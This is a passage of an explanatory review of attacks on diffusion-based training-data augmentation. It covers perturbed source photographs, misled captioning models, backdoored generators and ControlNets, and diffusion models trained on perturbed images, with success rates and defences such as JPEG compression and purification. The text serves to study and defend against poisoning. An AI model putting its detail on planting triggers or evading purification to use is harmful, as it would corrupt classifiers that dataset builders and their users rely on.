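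The similarity score doesn't show whether the output looks like a tiger or is just a mess. PhotoGuard's diffusion version got an even lower similarity, 0.662, although it was not designed to produce a tiger or any other animal. It was also allowed larger changes, up to 16 out of 255. None of the six measures in the main comparison records how often a person or a classifier would call the output a tiger, which a poisoner would need to know. Lee and colleagues had no strong reason to report this because, as they note, an edit doesn't have to resemble the target closely for the protection to work; losing the original content is usually enough.

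Their prompts also differ from those of most augmentation tools. Half named a different class, such as "a photo of a dog" for a picture of a cat. The other half named the true class in a new setting, such as "a cat on the sand", which is close to ordinary augmentation. In a separate test, the prompts gave only a setting, such as "at the beach", and similarity fell by 0.113, from 0.668 to 0.555, compared with a drop of 0.071 in the main test. The two tests used different prompts, so the drops aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the wedding example in suggesting that naming the subject limits how much the output changes. Tools whose prompts never mention the class would be more vulnerable.

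The evidence for an invisible change of class consists of a few striking pictures and no success rate. It is enough to take the mechanism seriously, but not to estimate how many planted photographs would lead to wrong labels in a pipeline that prompts with the true class. This is especially so at a strength of 0.8, where the prompt determined the class of nearly every picture in the GeNIe tests with unperturbed sources.

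### Instruction-based editors

DiffuseMix's prompts don't name a class, so by the reasoning above, its editor, InstructPix2Pix, should be easier to attack than tools that use prompts that do, such as "a photo of a dog".

Lee and colleagues tried their perturbation on InstructPix2Pix without recomputing it for that editor. Similarity to the source fell from 0.810 to 0.729 on their generated pictures, and from 0.803 to 0.706 on a set of real photographs. These drops are slightly larger than those on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model used to make the perturbation. The transfer isn't very surprising, since InstructPix2Pix is itself a version of Stable Diffusion, but it means an attacker would have needed to guess only the model family.

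They also tested 100 pairs of pictures and written instructions from MagicBrush, a hand-annotated editing dataset, and added a comparison with EditShield, a 2024 protection method designed for instruction-based editors. Pictures with EditShield perturbations were the least similar to their sources (0.688), followed by those with the universal perturbation (0.707) and PhotoGuard's encoder version (0.717). All these perturbations came from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Again, the scores measure disruption, not whether any edited picture showed a convincing member of another class.

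Perturbations had less effect on newer architectures. On Stable Diffusion 3, which replaces the older denoising network with a transformer, the universal perturbation lowered similarity only from 0.768 to 0.720, and every other method tested was also less effective than on the older models. A dataset builder who uses a recent generator may therefore be safer from perturbations made for an old one. But if the recent generator's weights are public, someone could compute a perturbation for it directly, and a transfer test doesn't measure how well that would work.

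DiffuseMix keeps half of the source photograph, which would also limit the damage. Even if the edited half showed a tiger, the picture would be confusing but its label would still be partly correct.

### When a protected picture ends up in a dataset

Suppose a photographer runs her dog pictures through a protection tool before posting them online, to stop strangers from editing them. A dataset builder scrapes the pictures, labels them "dog" and feeds them to an augmentation tool, which produces pictures that no longer show dogs. The new pictures keep the "dog" label, so the training set now contains wrong labels, although nobody intended this.

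Someone who perturbs her photographs with PhotoGuard is not poisoning source images by the definition used here, because she does not intend to affect anyone's labels. However, her files could be identical to a poisoner's, since PhotoGuard's objective has the same form as a poisoner's and differs only in the target. A builder who finds a perturbation in a photograph can therefore tell that someone altered it, but can infer very little about why.

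It is hard to blame the photographer, since she altered her own pictures and the builder used them in just the way she was trying to prevent. It is fairer to make demands of the people who design protection tools, because they choose the target. A grey or garbled output protects a picture from editing, and a builder who sees one can tell that something went wrong. A convincing tiger also protects the picture, but it can slip into a training set under the label "dog". If both targets protect equally well, the grey one is safer for everybody else. It is uncertain whether they do, because specific targets have practical advantages. Lee and colleagues' method adds one ready-made pattern to any picture with almost no computation, while PhotoGuard needed about 8 seconds of graphics-card time per picture for its encoder version and 212 seconds for its diffusion version.

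Protected pictures could also become common, because protecting them takes few resources. Salman and colleagues argued that the companies developing diffusion models, rather than individual users, should carry out and support the protection. If a large photo-sharing site applied it to every upload, accidental corruption of this kind could easily become more common than deliberate attacks. If the site also used one universal perturbation with one target, such as a tiger, pictures generated from dogs, cats and trucks would all shift towards tigers while keeping their different labels.

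Ruined pictures could also do some harm here if the protected photographs are concentrated in one class. For example, if most of a dataset's horse pictures came from a single agency that protects its whole catalogue, the generated horses would share a kind of damage that the other classes lack. A classifier could learn to associate that damage with the label "horse". This is speculation based on how classifiers usually behave, not a measured result.

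Collectors may notice flaws in a perturbed source image before it is used to generate new pictures. In a small study by Lee and colleagues, 20 people looked at perturbed pictures and picked out those with obvious flaws. The universal perturbation drew 38% of votes at its normal size and 47% at the larger size of 16 out of 255. But visible grain doesn't change the subject of a photograph, so a collector who notices it would probably still label a picture of a dog "dog".

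A builder who finds a perturbation could try to remove it and keep using the picture. But if a photographer added it to prevent editing, removing it defeats her protection and goes against her fairly clear wishes. Dropping the picture from the augmentation step respects those wishes and avoids possible wrong labels, and the builder doesn't have to work out whether the perturbation was an attack.

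## Whether the perturbation survives collection and redrawing

Before a perturbed photograph of a dog can become a mislabelled picture, a photo-sharing site compresses it, and a dataset builder crops and resizes it. The augmentation tool then encodes it, perhaps with a different generator from the one the attacker expected, adds random noise, and redraws it under a prompt that probably contains the word "dog". Any of these steps could weaken the perturbation. Researchers have measured the effects of most of them separately, usually to test how well image protection survives them.

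### Recompression, resizing and cropping

JPEG compression splits a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of broad and fine wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern, rounding the finest most coarsely because people hardly notice the loss. Faint perturbations consist largely of fine patterns, so compression damages them badly. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reported successful edits of protected photographs after compression. It also noted that compression can happen inadvertently, such as when a computer saves a screenshot as a JPEG.

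Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured how much JPEG compression weakens perturbations in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* Textual inversion teaches a generator a new word for an object from a handful of photographs. This is a different task from redrawing a photograph, but perturbations made with PhotoGuard and similar methods disrupt it too. The researchers scored how closely the generator's pictures of an object resembled real ones. Clean photographs gave 0.46, perturbed ones gave 0.21 on average across six perturbation methods, and perturbed ones after JPEG compression gave 0.37. Compression therefore restored almost two thirds of the lost resemblance.

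They also compared the pixel changes before and after compression. Before compression, most pixel values had moved by nearly the full permitted amount, up or down. Afterwards, the changes followed a bell curve around zero, much like random errors. A perturbation works because thousands of tiny changes push the latent in the same direction, and after compression many of them no longer do.

But they used a quality setting of 25, which is harsher than most websites use. Milder processing seems to weaken the perturbation less. In *PREEMPT*, Tang and Bharati (2026) applied PhotoGuard and three similar methods to artworks, portraits and photographs of objects, and measured how similar each picture remained to its original, with 1 meaning identical. PhotoGuard alone lowered the score by 0.100. When they processed clean and perturbed pictures identically, the gap between their scores was 0.093 at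 JPEG quality 70, 0.085 at quality 50, 0.091 after blurring and 0.084 after cropping and resizing. By this measure, the perturbation lost only 7% to 16% of its effect.

That test did not include a generator, however. The scores show that a processed picture still differs from the original, but the difference may no longer mislead an encoder. In longer tests, Tang and Bharati applied four steps that mixed this kind of processing with AI edits, and the perturbed pictures still ended up further from their originals than clean pictures put through the same steps. Some of the effect evidently survives, but how much would remain after an ordinary upload followed by a crop is still unknown.

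### A different generator

The attacker tunes a perturbation to a particular encoder. Another encoder weights the pixels differently, so some pixel changes whose effects added up in the first encoder will cancel out in the second.

A perturbation can lose most of its effect on an unfamiliar generator and still have much more effect than random grain. In the simple linear picture from the previous section, suppose that only 60% of the pushes on a latent number still point the right way. The other 40% cancel most of them, so the number moves 20% as far as before. With 10,000 pixel values, that is still about 35 times as far as random grain would move it.

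Lee and colleagues' universal perturbation lost about a third of its effect on Stable Diffusion 3 but kept all of it on InstructPix2Pix. Guo and colleagues' perturbations also disrupted later versions of Stable Diffusion.

All of these tests measured general disruption. There are far fewer ways to turn a picture of a dog into a convincing cat than to spoil it, so a change of class probably transfers less well than these figures suggest. But an attacker may not need much transfer, since so many augmentation projects use version 1.5.

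### Redrawing as a form of purification

The best reason to doubt that source-image poisoning would work is that image-to-image augmentation closely resembles purification, a known defence against perturbations. Purification adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a generative model. Most augmentation tools do the same, often with more noise, so they might remove the perturbation as a side effect.

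Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, set out the reasoning behind the best-known version, DiffPure. They wanted to protect a finished classifier from perturbed test pictures, and they did so by passing every picture through a diffusion model first. Let p₀ be the distribution of clean pictures and q₀ the distribution of perturbed ones, and let pₜ and qₜ be the same two distributions after noising up to time t. Nie and colleagues proved that

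∂D_KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)/∂t ≤ 0

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance between distributions that Guo and colleagues used in their attack. As the noise grows, noisy clean pictures and noisy perturbed pictures can only become more alike. With enough noise the denoiser has almost nothing left by which to tell them apart, and it draws a clean picture from either.

Noise also wears away the content. Their second result limits how far the purified picture x̂ can end up from the original clean picture x. With high probability, and if the network's outputs stay within a fixed range,

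‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C₁ · √(e^(2γ) − 1) + C₂ · γ

Here δ is the perturbation, γ grows with the amount of noise, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on the noise. With no noise, γ is zero and only the perturbation separates the two pictures. As noise increases, the other two terms grow, because redrawing can also change the picture. Nie and colleagues therefore look for a middle setting, with enough noise to hide the perturbation but too little to remove what the label refers to. They expect this setting to be fairly low, since perturbations are small. In one demonstration on faces, with perturbations of up to 16 out of 255, they ran 30% of the noising process.

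DiffPure worked well on the task it was built for. Against a strong standard attack, it classified perturbed test pictures more accurately than classifiers trained on perturbed examples did, by up to 5.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points on ImageNet.

Two later studies applied the idea to training pictures, which is closer to the case here. Both studied "unlearnable" images, which are correctly labeled photographs with a faint added pattern. A classifier trained on them learns to link the label with the pattern instead of the content, so it fails on ordinary photographs. Some people use such patterns to stop others from training on their pictures, but an attacker could also use them for sabotage.

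Jiang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security*, trained a diffusion model on unprotected pictures and used it to redraw the unlearnable ones. Extra guidance kept each result close to its source. The table gives their results for error-minimising noise, one of the standard patterns.

| Dataset | Unlearnable pictures | After redrawing | Clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
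| CIFAR-10 | 21.2% | 93.1% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.8% | 70.9% | 78.8% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 13.9% | 94.7% | 96.2% |

The diffusion model raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 89.3% even though it had been trained only on house numbers, a subject CIFAR-10 doesn't include. On CIFAR-100, accuracy reached only 52.9%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, had less success with diffusion alone. They assumed a defender with very few clean pictures, so they trained their diffusion model on a set 4% the size of CIFAR-10's training data. Across eight kinds of pattern, average accuracy was 27.3% with no defence and 60.2% after redrawing. When they also turned some pictures grey at random and added light noise to all of them, the average rose to 83.8%. Clean pictures with no defence gave about 95%.

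The 60.2% average covers very different cases. Redrawing almost completely removed three fine-detail patterns, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, but three patterns made of broad patches of colour mostly survived, with accuracies of 27% to 40%. Noise covers fine detail faster than broad patches, so a builder can't assume that redrawing removes every kind of perturbation.

On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues tested three patterns, and accuracy without a defence was 40.8%, 51.3% and 25.7%. Their full method raised all three to around 60%, but JPEG compression did about as well. Both defences also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, from 72.1% to 67.0% with the full method and to 66.2% with JPEG.

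The two studies disagree about error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues got 27.5% from diffusion alone, while Jiang and colleagues list 91.0% for an earlier diffusion method. The most likely reason is that the earlier method was trained on the full clean training set of 50,000 pictures, while Wang and colleagues' was trained on about 2,000. Stable Diffusion was trained on far more pictures than either, so on this evidence it should be good at moving a perturbed picture back towards natural images.

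### What redrawing may leave behind

A natural-looking image can still show the wrong animal, though. In the purification studies, the perturbations were meant to fool a classifier, even when Nie and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested attacks designed with knowledge of the diffusion model. Source-image poisoning targets the diffusion model itself, so the perturbation doesn't need to appear in the output. If the tool draws a cat from a photograph of a dog, the new image has the wrong label even if none of the perturbation remains.

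In their comparison, Styborski and colleagues tested this situation with a defence called regeneration, which adds noise to each photograph and redraws it with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator under attack. Perturbed photographs scored 0.19 on average with regeneration and 0.21 without it, while clean photographs scored 0.46 either way. The redrawing therefore preserved the perturbation's effect along with the object.

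The order of operations may explain both this and why faint perturbations mostly failed against SDEdit. Like SDEdit, DiffPure adds noise to the pixels, where a perturbation is small. If unrelated photographs differ by about 80 at each pixel value, a perturbation of 16 is a fifth of the distance between them, and a modest amount of noise can hide it without hiding the subject. Stable Diffusion instead encodes the picture first and adds noise to the latent.

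In the ratio D · √(aₜ / (1 − aₜ)), which measures how distinguishable two noisy latents are, D is now the distance by which the perturbation has moved the latent. If it has moved the latent of a dog all the way to that of a tiger, then D is the full difference between the two pictures, and noise that hides the perturbation also hides the difference between dog and tiger. Real perturbations move the latent less far, so less noise should hide them. But DiffPure relies on noise hiding the perturbation well before it hides the picture's content, and that margin is much smaller after encoding.

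Tang and Bharati found that AI editing increased the effect of perturbations. Before editing, PhotoGuard's perturbation lowered similarity to the original by 0.100. After a single edit with InstructPix2Pix, clean pictures scored 0.729 on average and pictures perturbed with PhotoGuard scored 0.453, a gap of 0.276. For AdvDM, a method that attacks the denoising network, the gap grew from 0.128 to 0.459. These scores measure overall similarity, so they can't be used to tell how many pictures changed class.

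InstructPix2Pix starts from pure noise and conditions every denoising step on the source image's latent. The purification argument hardly applies to it, because no noise is added to that latent. DiffuseMix uses this editor with prompts that don't name the class, so an attacker faces neither the added noise nor the class-naming prompts that are obstacles in other designs. DiffuseMix does, however, keep half of the original photograph.

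A builder whose tool does add noise to the source could increase the noise, but stronger noise can also remove parts of the image the builder needs. PDMPure, another purifier in the textual inversion comparison, made the perturbations irrelevant, with all six methods scoring between 0.23 and 0.27. But clean photographs fell from 0.46 to 0.25, so it had removed much of the object along with the perturbations. Wang and colleagues saw a milder version of this trade-off when they varied the noise in their full method. Average accuracy was 79.8% with 50 noising steps, 83.8% with 100 and 81.6% with 150. The fine pattern that was hardest to remove needed at least 100 steps, while accuracy on the easily removed patterns fell three to five points between 50 and 150 steps. Jiang and colleagues had the same problem and found that several gentle passes worked better than one strong one.

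Strong noise causes label drift in augmentation, and the amount of drift depends on the prompt. For everyday objects, high noise strength and a prompt such as "a photo of a dog" should remove most of a perturbation and still produce dogs. For bird species that the generator draws badly, builders have good reason to keep the strength low, which leaves most of the source image, and presumably most of the perturbation, in place. An attacker would also need a smaller change to move a picture from one bird species to a similar one than to turn a dog into a tiger.

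Styborski and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that low strengths are riskier. They divided the noising process into 1,000 steps and found that perturbations do most of their damage in roughly the first 600. When they restricted textual inversion to the noisier steps above 600, the score for one perturbation method rose from 0.10 to 0.21. Restricting it to steps above 700 raised the score to 0.28. A tool running at a strength of 0.25 introduces the source image at about step 250, well inside the range where perturbations are effective, while a tool running at 0.9 introduces it at about step 900.

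None of these studies measured the trade-off in augmentation, and it is unclear whether anyone has. A simple way to test it directly would be to redraw perturbed and untouched copies of the same photographs at several noise strengths, then have people count the pictures that no longer fit their labels. The untouched copies would give the rate of drift at each strength, and any additional mismatches among the perturbed copies could be attributed to the perturbation. Without such a test, it remains a guess whether any noise strength avoids both problems.

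### Prompts that name the class

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* that edits of perturbed photographs often followed the prompt more closely than edits of the originals did. This result ought to worry users of protection tools and reassure dataset builders.

One study used PhotoGuard to perturb images from Flickr8k, a collection of about 8,000 captioned photographs, and edited the clean and perturbed versions with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each photograph was edited with one prompt close to its caption and one far from it. For a photograph of a girl in a pink dress going into a wooden cabin, the close prompt described a boy in a blue shirt going into a brick house, and the far prompt described two cats on a couch. Two automatic scores measured how well each edited image matched its prompt. With close prompts, the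 edited image from the perturbed version matched at least as well as the one from the clean version for 54% of photographs on one score and 62% on the other. With far prompts, the shares were 62% and 68%.

These shares would be about 50% if perturbations made no difference, so the effect was modest. It was larger when the prompt asked for a change of artistic style, with shares of 78% and 68% for ordinary photographs. For paintings protected with two other tools, the shares were only 54% to 57%.

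Their explanation is that the perturbation makes the latent noisier at every step, and the generator replaces noisy areas with new content based on the prompt. To check this, they replaced PhotoGuard's perturbation with random noise, and the match with the prompt improved in the same way. The explanation also fits Tang and Bharati's later finding that edits of perturbed pictures resemble their sources less, since the prompt contributes more to the result when the source image contributes less.

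The evidence is mixed. In the inpainting tests by Choi and colleagues, PhotoGuard made edits match their prompts less closely, though the difference almost disappeared with unfamiliar masks. But they tested far fewer pictures, most of them portraits, and inpainting models copy part of the source directly, so the larger test is probably the better guide to ordinary augmentation.

If the effect carries over, a prompt that names the correct class protects the inherited label, because weakening the dog's features in the latent gives the word "dog" more influence. But this is not an established defence, because Tang and colleagues tested only prompts that asked for changed content, not prompts that named what the photograph showed. A perturbation that adds tiger features to the latent, instead of only weakening the dog's, would also compete with the prompt.

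The effect would differ for other designs. GeNIe labels each picture with the class in its prompt, so a perturbation that made the output follow the prompt more closely would make the labels more accurate. DiffuseMix's filter-like prompts and Cap2Aug's automatic captions give less protection, because neither reliably names the true class.

DA-Fusion's prompts name the class with a token learned from the builder's own photographs by textual inversion, so perturbed photographs could corrupt the prompt as well as the source image. The drop from 0.46 to 0.21 that Styborski and colleagues measured shows how severe the damage can be when every photograph of an object is perturbed. They didn't test an attacker who supplied one photograph in five, who would presumably do less damage.

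They found a remedy that combines JPEG compression, training only on the noisier steps, and a mask that makes the generator learn from the object and ignore the background. Perturbed photographs scored 0.46 with all three, the same as clean ones with no defence. They scored 0.43 with only compression and the noisier steps, which need neither a mask nor a second network. The defences did not lower the score when there was no attack. Clean photographs scored 0.47 with those two steps and 0.48 with all three.

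## Other ways to poison generated training data

An attacker who can only supply photographs needs a perturbation that survives compression, added noise and usually a prompt that names the true class. An attacker who controls another part of the process can avoid most of these obstacles. Researchers have tested several such attacks, some through to a finished classifier, and often report success rates above 90%. Most of those rates depend on capabilities that someone who only posts photographs doesn't have.

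| Attack | What the attacker controls | The picture | Its label or caption | Hidden pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-image poisoning | Some source images | Shows the wrong class | Inherited, so it no longer fits | Not needed in the generated picture |
| Misleading a captioning model | Some images collected online | Shows the right thing | Wrong | A perturbation aimed at the captioning model |
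| Compromising the generator | The generator itself | Usually right, sometimes the wrong class | Whatever the user asked for | Usually a trigger |
| Altering the generator's training data | Some of the pictures the generator learns from | Right or wrong, depending on the attack | Whatever the user asked for | Sometimes |
| Corrupting the augmentation step | The code that makes the pictures | Right | Right | A trigger |

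The success rates are also hard to compare with each other. Depending on the study, a success can be a wrong caption, a generator that fails to draw what the prompt describes, or a classifier that outputs the attacker's chosen label when a trigger is present. None of the studies counts wrong inherited labels.

### A captioning model that writes the wrong words

Text-to-image generators learn from captioned pictures, and many developers now have a captioning model write the captions. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13 popular generators to see how common this is. It found no information about the training data for three of them. Among the rest, every generator since OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in 2023 learned from machine-written captions. Only OpenAI and Google used their own captioning models, while the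 other developers used public ones, which an attacker can download and study.

A captioning model protects its users from the simplest kind of poison, an image posted with false text. If someone posts a photograph of a statue with the text "cat", the model replaces the text with a caption about a statue. Wu and colleagues instead perturbed the photograph so that the model generated a caption about a cat. Their search for the perturbation has the same form as the encoder version of PhotoGuard, but it targets the part of the captioning model that turns a picture into a list of features. People still see a statue, but the model generates its caption from features that now resemble those of a chosen photograph of a cat.

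They counted an attack as successful only if the caption named the cat, didn't name the statue, and matched the cat photograph better than the statue photograph. With changes of up to 16 out of 255, the attack fooled three public captioning models 71% to 73% of the time on one collection of pictures and 89% to 93% on another. Wu and colleagues suggest that the first collection was harder because many of its pictures show a single object on an empty background, which leaves less room to hide a perturbation.

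They then fine-tuned three generators (Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX) on 12,500 captioned pictures, including 125 miscaptioned ones for each of 25 concepts. When prompted for one of those concepts, the generators produced images of something else 94% to 99% of the time, as measured with CLIP, compared with about 9% for an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 2.1.

These conditions favored the attacker, because miscaptioned pictures made up a quarter of the training set and the researchers included only those that had already fooled the captioning model. However, they also trained an older generator from scratch on about 500,000 pictures, of which only 2.5% were miscaptioned, and it still failed 97% of the time. An attacker probably needs a large share of the pictures of one concept rather than of the whole dataset. In a smaller test, 25 miscaptioned pictures per concept caused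 a 58% failure rate.

For comparison, Wu and colleagues paired unperturbed pictures with wrong captions. The perturbed pictures did more damage on Stable Diffusion 2.1 (95% against 85%), but on the two larger generators the difference was only a percentage point either way. The wrong captions therefore seem to cause most of the harm, and the perturbation matters mainly as a way to produce them.

The study's abstract reports success of "over 73%" against commercial captioning services. This figure measures how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew the wrong thing after the researchers fine-tuned it only on perturbed pictures that had fooled the services. The rate was 82% with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The perturbed pictures themselves fooled Microsoft's service 42% of the time and Google's 45%. A real attacker could also discard the failures, since anyone can buy captions from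 these services, but would need to make about 300 pictures to get 125 that fool Microsoft's. When the researchers reported the problem, Microsoft judged that it had no security impact.

### What it costs to defend the captions

Compressing the pictures as JPEGs before captioning stopped the basic attack completely. A filter that measured how well each picture fitted its caption caught every poisoned pair, but it also discarded 5% of the good ones. Both defences did much worse against an attacker who knew about them in advance. The miscaptioning rate went back up to 89% despite the compression, and the filter caught only 6% of the poisoned pairs.

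DiffPure, the purification method of Nie and colleagues, held up better against this better-informed attacker, cutting miscaptioning to 1.7%. But it also degraded the pictures and made the captions so much less accurate that a common quality cutoff would have discarded more than a quarter of the training set. Purifying 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one graphics card.

That works out at about 45 seconds per picture, which is far too slow for a company training on many millions of pictures. Someone augmenting a set of 1,000 photographs could do it in about 12.5 hours. Wu and colleagues' argument about computing time is therefore convincing for large generators but applies much less to the small projects that benefit most from augmentation. The loss of picture quality would still be a problem for these projects, particularly if their classes differ in fine details.

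Wu and colleagues also used three captioning models and picked one of their captions for each picture. When the choice was highly random, miscaptioning fell to 38%, but the generator still drew the wrong thing 60% of the time.

### How this bears on source images

Of the attacks in the table, misleading a captioning model requires capabilities closest to those of a source-image poisoner. In both cases the attacker only places altered pictures where somebody will collect them, and the victim's software creates the mismatch. Wu and colleagues have shown that captioning models can be misled this way and that the effect can carry through to a trained model.

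They did not test redrawing the picture, the step that matters most for source-image poisoning. In their pipeline, a captioning model receives the perturbed photograph directly, without the added noise and class-naming prompt that should make most augmentation tools harder to fool. They also trained a generator rather than a classifier.

The captioning results apply more directly to augmentation tools such as Cap2Aug, which prompt the generator with an automatic caption. If a perturbation makes the captioning model describe a photograph of a dog as a cat, the generator receives a dog photograph and a prompt for a cat. The GeNIe tests also paired photographs with prompts for another class, though the photographs were unperturbed, and most of the results showed the prompt's class.

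If a perturbation fools the captioning model 90% of the time and the generator follows the wrong prompt 98% of the time, as it did in those tests at a noise strength of 0.8, about 88% of attempts would produce a picture of a cat that inherits the label "dog". This is a rough calculation from two separate studies, and ordinary compression on a photo-sharing site might defeat the attack at the start, as it did with the basic version. Still, this route to a wrong label is more plausible than the others because it relies on the generator following its prompt rather than on fooling it.

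This attack is also easy to guard against. The builder already has a label for every source image, so they can compare captions with labels before generating anything and notice, for example, a caption that describes a cat for a photograph labelled "dog". The builder could also add the class name to the prompt, although this gives up some of what Cap2Aug was designed to achieve.

The location of the perturbation also affects later checks. A miscaptioned picture still carries its perturbation when a filter examines it, so the attacker can try to fool both the captioning model and the filter. In source-image poisoning, the filter would examine a newly generated cat image, whose pixels the attacker controls only indirectly. A filter that compares pictures with labels should therefore be harder to fool in this case, though nobody seems to have measured this.

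### A generator that arrives with a backdoor

Few developers train their own generators; they download one that a stranger may have modified. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a modified generator that generates every class correctly but adds a faint trigger to its pictures of one class, such as golf balls. The developer prompts it with ordinary class names and receives good pictures with correct labels. A classifier trained on these pictures acquires a backdoor that lets the attacker use the trigger to make it answer "golf ball".

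Lu and colleagues built such generators by training them on photographs, with a trigger added to those of the target class. They then trained classifiers on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. On CIFAR-10, with generators trained from scratch, the attack success rate ranged from 63% to 99.6% across five kinds of trigger when every training picture of the target class carried the trigger, and from 14% to 76% when only half did.

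The classifiers were also slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than one trained only on real photographs (at least 94.1%, compared with 93.8%). Someone building a classifier this way would see the improvement they expected from augmentation and have no reason to suspect anything.

Training a large generator from scratch is expensive, so a real attacker would more likely fine-tune an existing one. When Lu and colleagues simply fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures with a fine-grained trigger, the attack worked only 2.5% of the time. They give three reasons: the generator's earlier training makes it resist unfamiliar fine patterns, its encoder loses much of the fine detail, and denoising treats what remains as noise.

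The success rate rose to 46.5% with a sturdier trigger and a training objective designed to preserve it. A plain pattern of stripes reached 63.7%. But in these tests the researchers used stronger triggers on the test pictures than on the training pictures, and the sturdier trigger was two and a half times as strong. The rates might be lower if the triggers on the test pictures were as faint as those on the training pictures.

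The advantage of stripes fits the purification results of Wang and colleagues, in which broad patterns survived redrawing better than fine ones. Stable Diffusion seems to reproduce faint, fine patterns poorly unless someone has deliberately trained it to do so.

For source-image poisoning, this is evidence only about whether a pattern can pass through the generator into the finished picture. Lu and colleagues used no source images, and their attacker controlled the generator's weights. An attacker who wants a generator to draw a cat doesn't need any pattern to appear in the output, so the 2.5% result doesn't suggest that changing the class would fail.

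*TEMPO-Diffusion* (Aiken, Branco and colleagues, 2026) presents generators that sometimes return a picture of the wrong class with a small magenta square in it. The picture then goes into the dataset builder's training set under the class the builder asked for. As in source-image poisoning, the builder's own tool produces dirty-label poison. The attacker needs no access to the generator once the builder has downloaded it.

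Aiken and colleagues point out that earlier backdoors in diffusion models required the attacker to control the random noise from which generation starts, which an attacker cannot do on somebody else's computer. Their backdoor also activates by chance. Under ordinary sampling, between 2.7% and 28.5% of requests for the affected class returned the attacker's version, depending on the dataset.

Even the lowest rate, 2.7%, was enough to affect a classifier. The dataset was a new collection of Canadian and US road signs with 40 classes. About 27 of the 1,000 pictures generated for the affected class were bad, and the resulting classifier gave the attacker's answer on 100% of the triggered test pictures. When the same generator was run in a faster way, the share of bad pictures was slightly higher, at 3.9%, but the success rate fell to 54%. More poison should not do less damage, so small differences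 between these figures probably mean little.

The magenta square was supposed to change the classifier's answer for only one class, but despite the high success rates, it also affected the answers for triggered pictures of other classes. Aiken and colleagues conclude that backdoors aimed at a single class don't yet work as intended. When the square was meant to change the answer for every class, the attack worked as planned, with success rates of 69% to 98.5%. On the two road-sign datasets, no version of the attack lowered ordinary accuracy by more than about two percentage points.

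Each of the 27 wrong-class pictures contained a bright square that appeared nowhere else in the training set, and the success rate counts only test pictures with the same square. The result therefore does not show that 27 wrong-class pictures alone can ruin a classifier. Source-image poisoning produces wrong-class pictures without this marker, so ordinary accuracy is the relevant measure of their harm, and it barely changed on the road signs.

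Builders who work with unusual subjects may be the most exposed to a compromised generator. Stable Diffusion draws dogs well, so a builder with dog photographs can use a well-known version from a reputable source, but one working with images of blood cells or rare birds has more reason to try a specialised version that a stranger has fine-tuned and uploaded.

### A mark that switches the output

In one published attack, an altered input picture makes the generator draw something entirely different. The attack targets ControlNet, an add-on for Stable Diffusion that guides the layout of a new picture, for example with a line drawing of the outlines in an existing photograph. *Losing Control* (Lapid and Dubin, 2025) trained ControlNets on 1,000 pictures, of which 1%, 5% or 10% were poisoned. In each poisoned example, the photograph used to make the line drawing had a company logo in the corner,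 and the ControlNet was trained to produce a fixed pornographic or otherwise unsuitable image.

Afterwards, the generator gave normal results for line drawings without the logo, but when a drawing included the logo, it produced something close to the fixed image in 64% to 100% of cases, regardless of the prompt. With ten poisoned examples, the rate was at least 90% in three of the four combinations of dataset and generator, and 64% in the fourth.

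Poisoning more examples didn't always raise the success rate. For faces and Stable Diffusion 2, the rate was 98% with 1% of examples poisoned, 74% with 5% and 92% with 10%. Lapid and Dubin tested only 100 pictures per dataset, so some of this variation is probably chance, but a 24-point drop suggests that results also differ a lot between training runs.

The strength of the ControlNet's influence on the generator mattered much more. In separate tests with 5% poisoned examples, the attack had almost no effect at strengths below 0.4, where the highest setting tested was 1. Above 0.7, it worked almost every time in three of the four combinations. The number of denoising steps made little difference.

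The prompts in these tests named the picture's class, so the logo in the input overrode a prompt for the true class. A source-image poisoner would have to do the same, and earlier work on faint perturbations did not clearly show that this was possible. But the attacker had first trained the ControlNet to respond to the logo, which would have no effect on a clean ControlNet.

An attacker could combine source-image and generator poisoning by publishing a poisoned ControlNet and posting photographs that carry the mark. If a builder used both, the photographs would be labelled correctly, but their generated versions would show whatever the attacker had chosen. The same builder would have to use both, which seems unlikely for a random target but less so in a small field where everyone uses the same few models and datasets.

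Lapid and Dubin did not train a classifier on the results. Their choice of image may also make the attack look easier to catch than it is, because many pipelines already filter out pornography. A convincing picture of a different ordinary class would pass such a filter.

### A generator that learns from altered pictures

An attacker may also influence the generator through its training images, without altering its code or weights. In *Deceptive Diffusion*, Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024) studied what a generator learns from perturbed images. They perturbed 60,000 handwritten digits to fool a small classifier that was normally 99% accurate, and succeeded with 51,918 of them. They then trained a diffusion model on those 51,918 images, keeping the correct labels.

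People could still recognise the new digits the model drew, but the classifier misread 93.6% of them, compared with 0.5% when the researchers trained the same kind of model on clean digits. The new digits had no direct counterparts among the training pictures, so the model had learned the perturbation as part of what a digit looks like. It also reproduced the typical mistakes, such as which digit a perturbed nine is usually mistaken for, although nobody had given it that information.

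Beerens and colleagues also varied the share of perturbed pictures in steps of 20 percentage points, and the classifier's accuracy fell roughly in proportion. They suggest this is because every training picture has about the same influence. If so, an attacker who alters 1% of the training data should expect to affect about 1% of the output.

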